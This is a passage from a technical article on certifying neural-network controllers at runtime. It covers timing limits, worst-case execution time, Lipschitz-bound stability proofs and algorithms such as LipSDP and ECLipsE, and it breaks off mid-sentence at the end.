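Some delays do not reduce the time available for a check. In simulations of their racing drone, Bahnam and colleagues assumed that camera data arrive 17 milliseconds late, which is more than eight control periods. The drone can still issue a command every 2 milliseconds because one computer processes the images while another runs the control network. The software corrects the old position estimate with the acceleration and rotation measurements that have arrived since.

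A check could also run on a separate processor for several control periods. By the time it finished, the vehicle would have left the state being checked, so the check would have to predict further ahead. At its top speed of 28.23 metres per second, the racing drone travels 28 centimetres during a 10-millisecond check.

### Worst-case execution time

A check that usually finishes on time can still miss its deadline when the vehicle most needs it. The time budget has to cover the check's worst-case execution time (the longest it can take on the given hardware) rather than its average.

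Musau and colleagues check each command proposed for an F1/10 car by computing a set that contains every position the car could reach within the next second. They allow 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period for the check. The program first computes a coarse set, then repeats the calculation, halving the time step each round, for as long as it predicts that another round will fit. On the car's computer, at 1 metre per second, the check took 9.36 milliseconds on average. But the longest check in each one-minute run averaged 31.60 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.81 milliseconds, so some runs had checks that took even longer.

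Over 30 runs at 20 Hz, 0.03 per cent of the checks were late, or about ten out of 36,000. That may be acceptable for a slow model car with a fallback, but at 500 Hz the same proportion would mean a late check about every seven seconds. When Musau and colleagues allowed only 10 milliseconds, the proportion of late checks at that speed rose to 1.61 per cent.

The longest observed time is only a lower bound on the worst case, just as the largest sampled slope is for a Lipschitz constant. To prove an upper bound, engineers analyse the program's possible paths and the processor's timing. Musau and colleagues considered this too difficult for their car, which runs many processes that exchange messages under ordinary Linux.

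Part of the variation in run time comes from the algorithm. A network of fixed size does the same multiplications for every input. Over 1,000 timed runs of each network, Cao and colleagues found a standard deviation below 24 nanoseconds, which they attribute to the absence of branches that depend on the data. A standard deviation isn't a worst case either, but such code is much easier to analyse. An optimiser that repeats its steps until the answer is good enough can take a different number of steps for each input. On the drone in *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026), the network takes about 0.3 milliseconds, while the optimiser usually finishes within the 10-millisecond period but occasionally overruns. The run time of a certificate algorithm should likewise be nearly constant if the number of steps is fixed, and vary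 if the algorithm iterates to a chosen accuracy.

The machine also affects how long a check takes. If several programs share a processor, the operating system may pause the check to run something else, or another program may push the check's data out of the fast cache memory. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses one laptop to run an optimiser at about 500 Hz, a network at 50 Hz and a 500 Hz loop that includes state estimation. A check would compete with all of them, so timing it on an otherwise idle laptop would underestimate how long it takes. A real-time operating system helps by letting engineers give urgent tasks priority, but tasks on different cores can still slow each other down when they use the same memory.

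On embedded hardware, how the code uses the chip can matter as much as the algorithm. A simple implementation of the network in *Around the World* takes about 4,000 microseconds. The optimised one takes 594, partly because it keeps the weights in working memory instead of slower flash storage.

A powerful graphics card can be slower than an ordinary processor for a single small calculation. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026) reports 2.64 microseconds for one prediction on an FPGA, about 240 times faster than on an ordinary processor and 410 times faster than on a data-centre graphics card. The FPGA figure comes from a timing simulation, not a physical chip. The graphics card therefore needs about 1.1 milliseconds, which is over ten tokamak control periods. Graphics cards do much better with large batches, so they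 suit a check that covers many cells at once. FPGA designs often save time by rounding the weights, in which case the certificate has to cover the rounded network.

The practical way to handle this uncertainty is to treat a late check as a failed one. In the 100 Hz example, a timer stops the check after 5 milliseconds, and the fallback uses the 1.5 milliseconds reserved for it. Engineers then need a proven time limit for the timer and the fallback, which are simple, but not for the check. If the check is slow, the vehicle switches to its fallback too often, but the guarantee still holds. In the autopilot of Hegre and colleagues, the conventional controllers remain available while the network flies the vehicle, so they are suitable candidates for a fallback.

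### How often a certificate needs renewing

Computing a certificate can sometimes take longer than one control period. A global Lipschitz bound for frozen weights needs to be computed only once, before the first run. If the weights change, a new bound is needed for each update rather than for each command. For example, a network that updates its weights once a second and commands a drone at 100 Hz needs one new bound per hundred commands.

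The controller can also keep using the old, certified weights while a background task computes a bound for a copy of the new ones. If the bound is acceptable, the program replaces all the layers together between two commands, because replacing them one at a time would briefly create an uncertified mix of old and new layers. If the bound is too high, the program discards the copy.

Suppose a certificate needs 200 milliseconds of computation and the controller can spare 5 milliseconds in every 10-millisecond period. The certificate then takes 40 periods, so the drone can adopt new weights at most once every 0.4 seconds, and they always reflect data at least 0.4 seconds old. This delay doesn't matter if the drone's battery weakens over several minutes, but a drone that loses part of a propeller may crash before the new weights take effect.

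When an update can't wait, a rough bound may be enough for a while. If an update adds a matrix D to a weight matrix W, the spectral norm of W + D is at most the spectral norm of W plus that of D. The spectral norm of D is at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The program can compute that sum in one pass through the weights, which should take about as long as one inference for the small network of Hegre and colleagues.

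The rough bound gets looser with every update. For two layers with spectral norms of 2, the product bound is 4. An update that changes each matrix by at most 0.1 raises the bound to 2.1², or 4.41. After ten such updates it is 9, even if the changes have mostly cancelled out. A slower background calculation can replace the rough bound with a tighter one from time to time.

### Local bounds and moving states

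A local bound can stop holding even when the weights are frozen, because the state moves. If the bound holds within a distance r of the current state and the state moves at a speed of at most v, the bound lasts for at least r/v seconds. With a radius of 0.1 metres and a maximum speed of 2 metres per second, that is at least 50 milliseconds, or five control periods at 100 Hz.

The calculation uses some of that time. Suppose each certificate takes c seconds and the program starts the next one as soon as it finishes. A certificate centred on the state at time 0 becomes available at time c and has to last until the next one is ready at 2c, so c can be at most r/(2v), which is 25 milliseconds here. A program that has only 5 milliseconds in each period gets about 10 milliseconds of computation in that time. It can gain some time by centring the ball on the vehicle's predicted position at the end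 of the calculation.

The speed v must include every network input, not just position. If the inputs include an angle in radians and the drone is also turning at 10 radians per second, the combined speed is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2, and the same radius lasts less than 10 milliseconds. Some inputs have no useful speed limit. A camera image can change completely between frames when someone switches on a light, and a position estimate can jump when a new image corrects it. The program therefore has to check in every period that the input is still inside the ball, which takes only one distance calculation.

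A larger ball gives a bound that holds for longer but may be much worse. In the three-unit toy network, the steep piece starts 0.95 metres from the centre. If the car is at 0.8 metres and drifting outward at 0.2 metres per second, a ball of radius 0.1 metres gives a local bound of 0.5 that holds for half a second. Doubling the radius doubles the time, but the bound rises to 10.5 because the ball now reaches the steep piece.

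If the weights are frozen, engineers can avoid these deadlines by computing local bounds for a grid of regions in advance and looking them up during operation. This works for the toy car's single input, but dividing each of the twelve state variables that Cao and colleagues use for a drone into ten would give a trillion regions.

### Which certificates need milliseconds

The fastest controllers described here would gain nothing from computing a global bound quickly, because their weights stay fixed during operation. Degrave and colleagues did not change the weights after training. Bahnam and colleagues trained new networks during their two-day competition, but not in flight, so they could have spent minutes computing a certificate.

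If new weights take effect at the next command, their certificate must be ready within milliseconds. The limit is 5 milliseconds in the 100 Hz illustration and less than 1.4 milliseconds on the PX4 drone. On the tokamak it would be a fraction of 50 microseconds, so new weights would almost certainly have to be checked in the background before taking effect.

The other case is a local bound that must be recomputed as a fast vehicle moves, because the state space is too large for a table. At 2 metres per second, a radius of 0.1 metres allows 25 milliseconds to compute each certificate if only the position changes quickly. At the racing drone's top speed, it allows 1.8 milliseconds, slightly less than one control period.

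## What a Lipschitz bound proves about a closed loop

To prove anything about the vehicle, an engineer has to combine the network's Lipschitz bound with a model of the plant. The simplest model is linear. If x is the state now and x⁺ is the state one control period later, then

x⁺ = Ax + Bf(x),

where f is the network, the matrix A describes how the state changes without commands, and B describes how a command changes it. The target state is 0. Suppose for now that f(0) = 0, so a plant that reaches the target stays there.

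### Stability

Since f(0) = 0, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives ‖f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖. If ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the spectral norms of the two matrices, then

‖x⁺‖ ≤ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖L)‖x‖.

If the bracket is below 1, the loop contracts, meaning that the state's distance from the target is multiplied by at most that factor in each period. With ‖A‖ = 0.74 and ‖B‖ = 0.1, this requires L < 2.6. A network with L = 2 gives a factor of 0.94, so the distance halves within 12 periods. With L = 2.5 the factor is 0.99, and halving can take up to 69 periods. With L = 3 the bracket is 1.04, so the test is inconclusive and the loop may still be stable.

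The limit of 2.6 depends only on the plant, so the engineer can calculate it before deployment. When the weights change, the runtime check only has to compare the network's new Lipschitz bound with that limit.

A weight update can also change f(0), which a Lipschitz bound doesn't detect. Fortunately, the same inequality holds for the distance between any two states, so two copies of the plant that start apart move closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, which *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses for this purpose, the loop then has exactly one resting point and approaches it from everywhere. That point lies within

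‖B‖‖f(0)‖ / (1 − ‖A‖ − ‖B‖L)

of the target. With L = 2 and an output of 0.3 at the target, the distance is at most 0.5. A Lipschitz bound and one run of the network at x = 0 are therefore enough to limit the kind of steady offset that left the taxiing aircraft beside its centre line.

The contraction test is a special case of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If two stable systems feed each other and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. The network's gain is at most L, and the plant's gain from command to state is at most

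‖B‖(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + …) = ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

or about 0.385 here. The product is below 1 when L < 2.6, as before.

The theorem can succeed where the one-step test fails, because an engineer can calculate the plant's gain from its whole response. Suppose A has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). Without commands, the state decays to zero, but ‖A‖ is 1.21 because the second variable can temporarily increase the first, so the one-step test fails even for L = 0. Measuring the second variable in units four times smaller reduces ‖A‖ to 0.64, but the network's Lipschitz constant must then use the new units too.

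Small-gain conditions also show how a smaller L helps a designer. *Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a network with a feedback controller and an observer, a program that estimates quantities the sensors don't measure. In its stability proof, lowering the network's Lipschitz constant reduces the gains that the controller and observer need. The proof shows that the errors end up within a fixed distance of zero, but not that they converge to zero.

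### Reachable sets

If the state lies within r of a known point c, the network's command lies within Lr of f(c). The next state then lies within (‖A‖ + ‖B‖L)r of Ac + Bf(c). Repeating the calculation gives, for every future step, a ball guaranteed to contain the state, and each step requires one run of the network.

The balls can grow quickly. With ‖A‖ = 1.1, ‖B‖ = 0.1 and L = 2, the radius grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, or about 13.8 over ten steps, so a position known to within 5 centimetres at the start is known only to within 69 centimetres at the end. With L = 5, the ten-step factor is 110. Even with L = 0 it is 2.6, so a tighter bound on the network cannot reduce it below that.

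Much of this growth may be an artefact of the bound. For example, suppose a plant with a single state variable follows x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, where the command u comes from a network f(x) = −2x. The true factor is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so after ten steps the uncertainty has shrunk to 35 per cent of its original width. The Lipschitz ball is by then forty times too wide, because the bound also allows a network with the opposite sign, f(x) = 2x. Splitting the starting interval helps, since each smaller ball follows the path of its own centre, but the number of balls grows with the number of state variables, just as the number of cells does in an offline proof.

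A factor of 1.3 is also meaningless without the length of the step. If the ball grows by a factor of 1.3 in 100 milliseconds, it grows by a factor of roughly 1.03 in 10 milliseconds. A faster controller makes a one-step prediction quite accurate, but it doesn't improve the prediction over a full second.

Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, predict only one step and start afresh in the next period. Their plant is a simulated flexible aircraft wing with a controller that runs at 1 kHz. An optimiser first fills a database with states x̄, commands ū and the safe states x̄⁺ that follow. In operation, the controller averages the commands stored for neighbouring states and checks the result with an inequality of the form

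‖x⁺ − x̄⁺‖ ≤ L_x‖x − x̄‖ + L_u‖u − ū‖.

Here L_x and L_u bound how much the next state can change per unit change in the current state and in the command, respectively. For a linear plant, they are ‖A‖ and ‖B‖. If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance from x̄⁺ to the edge of the safe set, the next state is safe. Otherwise, a fallback takes over.

The inequality is sound if L_x and L_u are true upper bounds. But Kostelac and colleagues estimate the local constants during operation by nudging the state slightly and measuring how the model responds, and a slope sampled this way may be too low. The inequality also compares the two transitions under the same disturbance, whereas the real disturbance may differ from the stored one. As implemented, the filter is a reasonable safety measure but not a certificate.

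### A margin for measurement error

A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set, so a runtime check can predict the next state and test whether h is still non-negative there. The prediction is uncertain if the vehicle's actual state differs from the one used in the check. The command may also be uncertain, for example if the check starts from a predicted state before the network receives the latest measurement.

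Let x̂ be the state that the check uses, and suppose the true state and the network's input both lie within d of it. The command then differs from f(x̂) by at most Ld, and the next state differs from the prediction by at most (L_x + L_u L)d. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h, the next state is certainly safe when

predicted value of h ≥ L_h(L_x + L_u L)d.

Let L_h = 1, L_x = 1.1, L_u = 0.1 and d = 0.2, and let the predicted value be 0.3. The required margin is 0.26 for a network with L = 2, which passes, and 0.32 for one with L = 5, which fails. The largest L that passes is 4.

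The tightness of the certificate matters here. If the true constant is 2 but a crude calculation gives 5, the vehicle switches to its fallback unnecessarily. A slightly better sensor would also prevent this, since with d = 0.18 the network with L = 5 needs only 0.288.

However, if the check runs after the network has produced its command, u is known exactly and the only uncertainty left is the vehicle's position. The margin is then L_h L_x d, or 0.22, which doesn't depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, and both networks pass. So a fast Lipschitz bound is useful here mainly when the check has to start before the command exists, or has to cover many possible inputs at once.

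Errors in the plant model require a separate margin. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adds an unknown term to the plant's equations to represent wind or a payload. A network learns this term in flight, and a statistical method estimates a limit D on the error in each of its components. The controller then solves for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for the worst error within that limit. The guarantee is statistical because D is a statistical estimate. For the simplest kind of barrier, the margin is D times the sum of the absolute slopes of h along each state variable.

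Pan and colleagues also use a standard construction that solves the earlier problem with the lane, where no steering angle affects the rate of change of h = 1 − p². If h′ is that rate, the construction adds a second condition, ψ = h′ + αh ≥ 0, where the designer chooses the positive number α. For the taxiing aircraft,

ψ = −2pv sin θ + α(1 − p²).

With v = 5 and α = 5, an aircraft 0.9 metres to the right of the centre line violates the condition if it points outward by more than about 6 degrees. On the centre line, any heading satisfies it. Steering appears in the rate of change of ψ, so the controller can act on this condition while the aircraft is still inside the lane, but whether the wheels can turn far enough still has to be checked.

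### Size without direction

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes, but not the direction of that change. Without commands, the state of the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u moves 10 per cent further from its target each period. A network that always outputs zero has L = 0, the lowest possible value, yet the state doubles in a little over seven periods.

The contraction test correctly fails here, because the bracket is 1.1 even with L = 0. Changing the units doesn't help, because a plant that diverges without commands has ‖A‖ of at least 1 in every norm, so no bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can make such a plant pass the test.

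For such a plant, a small bound can prove that the loop is unstable. With f(0) = 0, the next state is at least (1.1 − 0.1L) times as far from the target as the current one. If L is below 1, this factor exceeds 1, so the state moves away from the target in every period. The plant needs a network that responds strongly enough and in the right direction. Both f(x) = −2x and f(x) = 2x have L = 2, but the first multiplies the distance by 0.9 each period and the second by 1.3.

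The remedy is to split the controller into a known stabilising part and a remainder. Writing f(x) = −3.6x + g(x) turns the loop into

x⁺ = 0.74x + 0.1g(x),

which has the norms of the first example, so it contracts if g has a Lipschitz constant below 2.6. For f(x) = −2x, the remainder is 1.6x and the bracket is 0.74 + 0.16 = 0.9, exactly the true factor. For the zero network the remainder is 3.6x, and the test fails as it should.

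This works only if the program bounds g as a whole. If it bounds the network and the linear part separately and adds the results, it gets 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 whether the network is −2x or 2x, because the separate bounds ignore the sign of the network's output.

The known part can also be an optimiser. Like the reactor scheme, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) treats the network's deviation from a stabilising model predictive controller as a disturbance. If the largest deviation is below a threshold, the state stays within its limits and settles near the target, at a distance that depends on the deviation's size. In the scalar loop, a deviation of at most e leaves the state within 0.1e/0.26, or about 0.38e, of the target.

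Convergence to the target is harder to prove this way, because the slope of the deviation has to be small as well. A deviation of 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, far above 2.6. In the experiments of *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), the Lipschitz constant of the deviation was generally orders of magnitude above the threshold that an earlier theorem required. The paper's method still proved convergence, even for very small networks. It uses integer variables to represent which ReLU units are on, so it can search over the network's linear pieces. The worst-case search time grows steeply with the number of units, so the method is poorly suited to a check between commands.

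Forcing the Lipschitz constant down can also make the controller perform worse. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with commands limited to between −1 and 1 and starting states spread evenly over the same range. A small ReLU network that commands −1.5x, clipped to the limits, reduces the average squared state to 1/36 after one step. They prove that no linear controller can get below 1/12. The 1/12 bound also holds for every network with f(0) = 0 and L ≤ 1, because its command never exceeds the state in magnitude, so the next state is at least half as large as the current one.

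### Local bounds and their regions

A local bound is valid in a proof only if the state is guaranteed to stay in the region where the bound holds. For example, the three-unit toy network has a Lipschitz constant of 10.5 globally and 0.5 within 0.95 of the centre. In the loop x⁺ = 0.74x + 0.1f(x), the global bound gives a bracket of 0.74 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.79, which fails the test because it is not below 1. The local bound gives 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.79, which passes, provided the state stays within 0.95 of the centre.

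In this case the region is a ball around the target, and each step brings the state closer to the target, so the state can't leave. If a disturbance pushes the state by up to w in each period, the state still remains in the ball as long as 0.79 × 0.95 + w ≤ 0.95, which allows w up to about 0.2. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) generalizes this by adding a requirement to the small-gain condition that the largest possible signal stays inside the region where the network's local bound holds.

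If a region isn't centred on the target, the state can leave it even without disturbances. Suppose the same bound of 0.5 holds for x between −0.2 and 1. From x = 0.9, the inequality guarantees only that the next state is within 0.71 of zero, so it might be −0.71, outside the region. The usual solution is to use a set where a Lyapunov function is below some level, since the state can't leave it. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) searches for the largest such set for plants whose state variables can't be negative. A linear version of its test takes less computation but often verifies a smaller set.

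For some plants, no proof of global stability can exist. In the example of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, the command can't exceed 1 in magnitude, so from any state beyond 2 the plant diverges whatever the controller does. At x = 2.1, even the strongest correction gives a next state of 1.5 × 2.1 − 1 = 2.15.

Wang, Weng and Daniel argue that a gain is usually a loose description of a network even when its local constant is exact. For example, suppose a network outputs 5x, cut off at −1 and 1. For states between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz bound allows commands of size up to 5, but the network's commands never exceed 1 in size. In the loop with coefficients 0.74 and 0.1, the contraction test fails because it gives 0.74 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.24, which is above 1. With the actual limit of 1 on commands, the next state is at most 0.74 + 0.1 = 0.84 in size, so a state that starts in the interval never leaves it.

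Based on this observation, their method assumes a range for the measurements, uses a verification tool to find the range of commands, and then calculates the range of measurements that those commands and disturbances can produce. If the new range fits inside the assumed one, the state stays bounded indefinitely. On a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the method gave a certificate five times better than the Lipschitz-based method. It also works for networks that have no Lipschitz constant because their outputs jump, for example due to rounding. The result is weaker in that it proves that the state stays bounded but not that it converges.

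### Certificates that keep direction

When the input of a ReLU changes by s, its output changes by t, which lies between 0 and s. This is equivalent to the quadratic constraint t(s − t) ≥ 0. A Lipschitz bound of 1 on the ReLU guarantees only that |t| ≤ |s|, so it also allows the output to move in the opposite direction from the input. Fazlyab and colleagues use quadratic constraints to calculate Lipschitz bounds, but one can also use them directly in a stability proof.

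*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) writes out the condition. Let δx be the distance vector from the resting point, let δu be the corresponding change in the command, and let V = δxᵀPδx, where P is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere else. V shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 in each period if

δxᵀ(AᵀPA − ρP)δx + 2δxᵀAᵀPBδu + δuᵀBᵀPBδu ≤ 0.

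The middle term depends on the direction of the command. It is negative when the command opposes the plant's own motion and positive when the command adds to it. The contraction test in effect replaces this term with its worst possible value.

To use the condition, a solver uses semidefinite programming to search for P and one non-negative multiplier per neuron such that the neurons' inequalities together imply that V shrinks. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses this approach to prove stability and to find a set of starting states from which the loop converges. It also extends the proof to plants with time delays and unmodelled dynamics.

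Calafiore and El Ghaoui apply the method to implicit networks, in which neurons may depend on each other in a loop. The hidden values η solve an equation of the form

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b),

where y is the measurement and φ applies the activation function to each entry. Ordinary feedforward networks are a special case. One of their examples controls the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which is unstable without the network. Their formula for the controller's Lipschitz bound gives 2.8, so the contraction test would give 1.2 + 2.8 = 4. The quadratic certificate succeeds, and it implies that the state more than halves in each period. In fact the controller leaves less than 2 per cent of it. The certificate also limits the total cost of control, with a bound 21 per cent above the exact value.

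That example has two neurons and one state variable, and the semidefinite program grows with each added neuron. The test can also fail to certify a controller that works, which Calafiore and El Ghaoui warn is a particular risk for ReLU networks on unstable plants. The method does not design a controller, so they train one first, test it, and train again if the test fails.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses fast Lipschitz calculations to summarise the earlier layers but keeps the coupling between the plant and the end of the network. The size of the stability condition then depends on the widths of the last two layers, however deep the network is. With ten layers of 64 neurons, the network's part of the matrix shrinks from 640 rows to 128, with 25 times fewer entries. The racing drone's network has only three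 such layers, so its part shrinks from 192 rows to 128. Small gain is a special case of the paper's condition, so the new test can prove everything that small gain proves and sometimes more.

The paper guarantees that pairs of paths approach each other over time, but it also gives a counterexample in which they don't settle at a common point. Convergence to a target therefore needs a further assumption.

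If a network learns in operation, a runtime check could sometimes recertify it after an update without solving a new semidefinite program. The check would keep the old P and multipliers, insert the new weights, and test whether the resulting matrix still has no positive eigenvalue. For a network with 96 hidden neurons, like the one on the PX4 drone, and a plant with 12 state variables, the matrix has 108 rows. Testing it takes roughly 400,000 arithmetic operations and no search. If the test fails, other multipliers might still work, so a solver can look for them in the background.

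## How Lipschitz bounds are computed

Whether a controller passes a stability test can depend on how someone calculated its Lipschitz bound. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The network's first weight matrix, W₁, has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its second weight matrix is the row W₂ = (1 1). When both inputs are positive, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and the slope in the steepest direction is the length of the vector (2, 1), which is √5, or about 2.236. When either unit is off, the slope is smaller. The exact Lipschitz constant is therefore about 2.236, below the limit of 2.6 in the earlier contraction example. Common methods return bounds from 2.236 to 2.828 for this network.

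### The exact constant

Listing the on-off patterns works here because there are only four. In general, each pattern that can occur corresponds to a region of inputs where the network is linear, and the exact constant is the steepest slope in any region. A single hidden layer of 96 ReLU units has at most 4,657 regions if the network has two inputs, so a laptop can check them all. With 12 inputs there can be about 7 × 10¹⁴ regions, and checking them at a million per second would take more than 20 years.

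*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The proof reduces a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, to this one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces the difficulty to the number of inputs, d. If a standard conjecture about logic problems holds, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as d.

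*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem stays hard even for convex networks, such as the two-unit example, when distances are measured in the ordinary way. It also shows that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is no easier in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, for two other ways of measuring distance, it is hard to approximate the constant even within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. With two hidden layers, approximation within any factor is hard, because an algorithm that was always right to within even a factor of a thousand could tell a constant of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard.

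These results concern the worst case among networks of a given size. The exact Lipschitz constant may well be computable for a controller with two inputs, but an upper bound is usually necessary for one with twelve.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

If one function has Lipschitz constant L₁ and a second has L₂, their composition has constant at most L₁L₂. ReLU has constant 1, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In the example, the norms are 2 and √2, and their product, 2.828, fails the test, although the true constant passes it.

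The product is too high because a layer's output does not always point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. W₁ stretches most along the first axis, where it turns a change of (1, 0) into (2, 0). W₂ stretches most along the diagonal, and it stretches (2, 0) by a factor of only 1. In a deep network these shortfalls multiply. If each of ten layers stretched its input by only 90 per cent of its maximum, the bound would be almost three times too high.

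The product also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Since ReLU(2x₁) = 2ReLU(x₁), the same function can be written with the identity matrix as W₁ and (2 1) as W₂, which brings the product down to the true Lipschitz constant, about 2.236. A program could therefore rescale every ReLU unit so that its incoming weights have length 1. Because rescaling sometimes raises the product, the program could compute it with and without rescaling and keep the smaller result, since both are valid bounds. This rescaling doesn't work for activations such as tanh.

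SeqLip, from the 2018 paper that proved the exact problem hard, tries to account for direction more systematically. Its formula takes a maximum over the possible slopes of the hidden units, and Fazlyab and colleagues point out that its designers search for this maximum with a greedy algorithm. If the search misses the maximum, the result is too low, so SeqLip as people normally run it isn't a certificate, although Luo and colleagues list it among the certified bounds.

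### One large matrix inequality

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, takes direction into account. If two inputs differ by d, the values entering the ReLU units differ by s = W₁d, and the values leaving them differ by some t. Each unit j satisfies tⱼ(sⱼ − tⱼ) ≥ 0, the quadratic constraint from the stability proofs. For another activation whose slope always lies between α and β, the constraint is (tⱼ − αsⱼ)(βsⱼ − tⱼ) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for a bound that follows from these inequalities, using no other information about the activations.

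To combine them, the solver gives each unit a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0. Suppose that

‖d‖² − ‖W₂t‖²/L² ≥ Σ λⱼ tⱼ(sⱼ − tⱼ)

for every possible d and t. In the real network the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side isn't either. The output change W₂t is then at most L times as long as d, which makes L a Lipschitz bound.

In the example, the multipliers 0.5 and 2 work with L² = 5. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives

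(d₁ − t₁/2)² + (d₂ − t₂)² + (t₁ − 4t₂)²/20,

and a sum of squares can't be negative. This proves the bound of 2.236, which is exact.

For larger networks, a computer writes the difference between the two sides as a symmetric matrix and checks that it has no negative eigenvalue. With two hidden layers the matrix is

```
    I           −½ W₁ᵀΛ₁          0
 −½ Λ₁W₁           Λ₁          −½ W₂ᵀΛ₂
    0           −½ Λ₂W₂      Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃/L²
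```

where I is the identity matrix and each Λ holds one layer's multipliers on its diagonal. The unknowns are the multipliers and 1/L². They enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints require matrices to have no negative eigenvalue. Solvers can find the global optimum of such a program. The biases are absent because they cancel when one subtracts one output from another.

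The result can still be too high, because LipSDP treats the units as independent. The three-unit lane-keeping network has an exact constant of 10.5. Its first two units are never on together, since one is on only at positive offsets and the other only at negative ones. LipSDP still adds both of their slopes to that of the steep piece and gets 11, while the product of the norms gives 17.4.

The norm of the product of a network's weight matrices, a common benchmark for Lipschitz bounds, is a lower bound on what LipSDP can return. Fazlyab and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant itself, but for the same lane-keeping network the norm is 11, which is above the true constant. If LipSDP's result equals this norm, LipSDP can't give a tighter bound for that network, but the true constant may be lower.

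Fazlyab and colleagues offer three versions. The first has a multiplier for each unit. The second has one for each layer, so it takes less computation but gives a looser bound. The third adds multipliers for pairs of units, but later counterexamples showed that its bounds can be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) presents a network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, yet the third version accepts an arbitrarily small L for it.

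The paired version mistakenly assumes that (t₁ − t₂)((s₁ − s₂) − (t₁ − t₂)) is never negative. If one unit's input rises from 1 to 2, then s₁ = t₁ = 1, and if another's rises from −3 to −1, then s₂ = 2 and t₂ = 0. With these values, the expression equals −2.

### Splitting the matrix by layer

For a network with n hidden layers of m units each, the large matrix has about nm rows, and the version with one multiplier per unit has about nm unknowns. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) estimate in *ECLipsE* that solving it takes computation on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16. For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues cut the network into short pieces, bound each piece and multiply the results. This reintroduces the flaw of the norm product wherever two pieces meet.

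ECLipsE splits the matrix without that loss. For a given change t in the first hidden layer, the input change that makes the quadratic expression smallest is d = ½W₁ᵀΛ₁t. Substituting it eliminates d and leaves tᵀM₁t, where

M₁ = Λ₁ − ¼Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁.

The first layer now contributes only M₁, a matrix with one row per unit. The program eliminates the next layer in the same way, and so on through the network. Starting from M₀ = I, the general step is

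Fᵢ = WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ,  Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢFᵢΛᵢ.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large inequality holds exactly when all the small ones do: every Mᵢ must have only positive eigenvalues, and so must Mₗ₋₁ − WₗᵀWₗ/L² at the last layer l. For given multipliers, the best bound is therefore

L² = σ_max(WₗMₗ₋₁⁻¹Wₗᵀ),

where σ_max is the largest singular value. The matrices Fᵢ have a direct meaning too: σ_max(Fᵢ) is the square of a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network between the input and the activations of layer i.

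LipSDP computes all the multipliers together, whereas ECLipsE goes through the layers in order and computes each Λᵢ to make σ_max(Fᵢ₊₁) as small as possible. This takes one small semidefinite program per layer and reduces the total computation to the order of nm⁴. The bound may be looser, because a multiplier that suits the next layer may be a poor one for the layer after that, but Xu and Sivaranjani describe the loss as minor. With only one hidden layer, there is no loss. In the two-unit example, ECLipsE gives the multipliers 0.5 and 2, M₁ has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal, and L² = 4 + 1 = 5.

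*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) derives a similar layer-by-layer calculation by treating the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. This method covers convolutional and pooling layers, which many camera-based controllers use. ECLipsE can handle a convolution only after it is written out as one very large matrix.

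### A closed form for each layer

ECLipsE-Fast removes the solver altogether. It uses a single multiplier λᵢ for each layer, so that

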